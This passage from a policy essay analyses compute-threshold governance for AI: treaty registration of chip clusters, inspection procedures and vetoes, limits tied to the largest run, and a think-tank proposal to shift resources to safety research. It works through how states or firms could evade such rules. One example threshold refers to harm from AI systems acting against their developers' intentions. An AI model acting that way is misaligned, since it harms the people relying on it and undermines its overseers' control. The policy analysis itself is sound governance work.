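A low first limit makes a developer give up far more compute to stay below it. Cutting a run from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP would remove 99.99% of its compute, while stopping just below a single limit of 10^26 FLOP would remove almost none. By the scaling formula used for compute limits, the larger cut would make the part of the model's loss that more training could remove about four times as large, if the formula holds over such a wide range. Total loss would rise by less, because some of it remains however long a model trains. Scher and colleagues also count low-precision operations in full, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise arithmetic.

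The monitored band also helps with a gap in the ban on fine-tuning. The treaty's definition of a training run doesn't settle whether successive runs on the same model count together, so a developer might fine-tune a model ten times, using 9 x 10^22 FLOP each time. However, each run would need approval, and inspectors could refuse if they recognized the pattern.

Registration forces an evader to hide its chips as well as its training. Under a single limit on compute, a company could openly own 4,000 chips, claim they served customers, and secretly train a model on them. Under the treaty, those chips would be in a monitored building, so the company would need another 4,000 unregistered chips to train in secret.

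Regular declarations also give inspectors a history to check later claims against, which a single limit on training compute does not. Owners would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would still count as working until officials certified its destruction. If a register listed 5,000 chips in March and 4,000 in June, the owner would have to account for the other thousand with a transfer approval or a destruction certificate.

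The treaty would also simplify the evidence needed to act, because officials would presume that unauthorized work above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors who found a large undeclared cluster could act without first proving what it had computed. Proving that might take months and would probably come too late.

### How much can the first stage see?

All these advantages depend on inspectors being able to find the evader. Scher and colleagues think that a cluster of 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one of 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even less feasible to enforce.

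Owners must register clusters far smaller than those searchers can reliably find. Under the assumptions of the 90-day example, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP in two years, which is 25 times the treaty's ban threshold and slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At $500,000 for every 16, the chips would cost about $31 million, which a government could easily afford. The low limits would not make the site any easier to detect from outside.

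Sales records and whistleblowers would have to cover much of this gap. The treaty gives owners 120 days to declare their chips, and they could use that time to hide some. Scher and colleagues consider a faster schedule for the largest sites, with data centers above 100,000 chips reporting within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following 30. This would match the inspectors' growing capacity, but Scher and colleagues warn that it might give states more opportunity to hide smaller clusters.

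### Delays and vetoes

The time between stages matters because large clusters compute quickly. At the rate of the example run, 32,000 chips perform about 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP a day, so they would pass the treaty's ban threshold within a day. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take about three days, and one of 1,000 about a month.

Under the treaty, a government that suspects another of cheating sends it a notice, which the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to explain. If the explanation isn't satisfactory, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. Once the council calls an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. The process takes at least six days, not counting the council's discussions. A cluster of 10,000 chips could far exceed the ban's limit in that time, so declared sites of that size need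 continuous monitoring, while the complaint procedure is better suited to smaller hidden sites.

The rule for approving inspections is a more serious weakness. The council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty allows each of them to keep gathering its own intelligence and, as a last resort, to act against a violator, but it leaves few options between a refused inspection and a confrontation. The parties could address this by treating a refusal as evidence of a violation, as the American rule on chip rental does when a data center won't identify its customers.

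Even without vetoes, each country can be inspected at most 20 times a year. In the earlier example, where inspectors chose at random among ten possible sites, 20 visits a year would catch a secret 90-day run about 40% of the time. With 250 possible sites, they would catch it about 2% of the time.

Approvals in the monitored band are also open to political abuse. Inspectors from either country can withhold permission, so a dispute over trade or Taiwan could stop medium-sized training everywhere and lower the effective ban to 10^22 FLOP. An appeal to independent experts would help, as would a deadline after which a run could start by default. But the deadline would give a government a reason to submit many declarations at once and hope that a suspicious one got through.

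The paperwork looks manageable. If 2,000 runs a year each took one inspector from each country three days, the work would occupy about 55 full-time inspectors. Both the number of runs and the time per run are guesses. Developers might submit far more runs than expected, because large searches for the best training settings also count as training runs.

### Who can change the limits?

The parties would have to revise the limits as they learned more. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could change them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could therefore restore a looser limit by withholding its approval. The approval requirement also protects against hasty weakening, which Scher and colleagues present as an advantage. But if better algorithms weaken a limit that stays the same, the requirement makes the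 halt easier to undermine.

Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a compute limit in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators might raise it if the models above it turned out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brought many small developers under the rules. They would also have to consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself. Two rival governments are unlikely to agree on all of this every year.

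Lowering the limits on an automatic schedule would avoid repeated negotiations, but the rules would soon apply to powerful personal computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as both hard and wrong to monitor. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the parties cut every limit to match, then after two years the ban would begin at about 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP and monitoring at about 1.1 x 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in less than a day. The registration limit for clusters would fall to about two chips.

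They propose banning research that reduces the compute needed to train general AI models. They estimate that a few thousand to tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview and keep track of many of them. But a small team with an idea and ordinary computers leaves much less evidence than a data center. They also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar jump could undo about two years of scheduled reductions without warning.

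### Limits tied to the largest known run

Regulators can also keep a limit current by tying it to the largest declared training run. For example, developers might have to notify inspectors of every run larger than a tenth of that size. This works reasonably well for rules aimed only at the leading companies, because the limit rises as they spend more.

A limit tied to the largest training run rises as runs grow, which is the wrong direction for a halt. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, so does the limit. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the effective compute allowed under the limit would grow about 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two. Once a halt stopped the record from growing, the limit would stay fixed, but better algorithms would still weaken it.

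A rival could also push the limit up deliberately. If a government declared a genuine but useless run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the previous record, the notification limit would rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and the government's other projects could grow tenfold without triggering notification. The run would occupy 320,000 chips for 90 days and cost about $1.4 billion at rental prices. A state that already owned idle chips would mainly pay for electricity, about $78 million at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Re-running samples of the training would confirm that the declared operations took place, but not that the run was worthwhile.

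Concealment would instead lower the limit. A state that hid its largest run would keep the record low, so its honest rivals would face tighter rules that it ignored. The two sides would also argue about the record, since outsiders can only estimate the compute behind most leading models.

A relative limit is especially dangerous if it defines the ban itself. If each new run could exceed the record by 50%, six successive runs could raise the record more than 11-fold without any violation. The parties could prevent this by fixing the record on the day the agreement began and allowing only downward changes afterward, but they would then have a fixed limit based on that record.

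### Shifting resources instead of halting

A tiered system doesn't have to end in a halt. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a milder final stage in its report on using AI systems to develop better ones, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The government would set thresholds for research activities that posed severe risks. If a company passed one, officials would consider encouraging it to move computing power and staff to safety research, protection against AI risks, or products for customers.

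The report gives examples of thresholds but doesn't set specific limits. The examples include a certain speed of improvement on ability tests, an efficient new method of breaking widely used encryption, and a certain amount of harm from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Passing a threshold "would trigger consideration" of a shift in resources, so officials could decide to do nothing. Fist and colleagues don't argue that a shift is justified now. They think the main value of the guidelines is the planning itself, and don't expect anyone to follow them exactly.

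A milder consequence gives developers less reason to cheat. Suppose shifting resources would cost a developer $2 billion, compared with $10 billion for a halt. If evasion still cost $1 billion and avoided 60% of the loss, it would save $1.2 billion, for a net gain of $200 million. A 10% chance of a $2 billion penalty would be enough to deter evasion, whereas the earlier example required a 25% chance of a $20 billion penalty.

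However, this version is harder to verify. An inspector can fairly easily check whether a cluster is switched off, but the same chips and engineers can work on safety or on more capable models, and some projects advance both. A company could relabel its research as safety work, much as Chinese firms relabeled office expenses as research. Tests of how fast models improve would also share the weaknesses of other capability evaluations. Actual harm is hard to manipulate if it is public, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

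The first stage would also depend heavily on what companies chose to reveal. Fist and colleagues support mandatory reports on risk management and incidents. They also want companies to publish how they divide their computing power among training, research and serving customers, but they advise against a law requiring it. A company approaching a threshold could therefore stop publishing the figures that mattered most.

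Fist and colleagues consider verification technology too immature for such a narrowly targeted agreement between countries. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people work on it worldwide. They recommend a public-private consortium to develop it and suggest that American and Chinese officials discuss common guidelines in their AI dialogue. Until the technology improves, they think a reliable agreement would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns.

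Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the report. In *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), he compares such proposals to adding pedals and sensors to a car, so that the industry could slow down or change direction in a crisis. The comparison describes both the proposal's strengths and its limits well, because the driver would still decide whether to brake.
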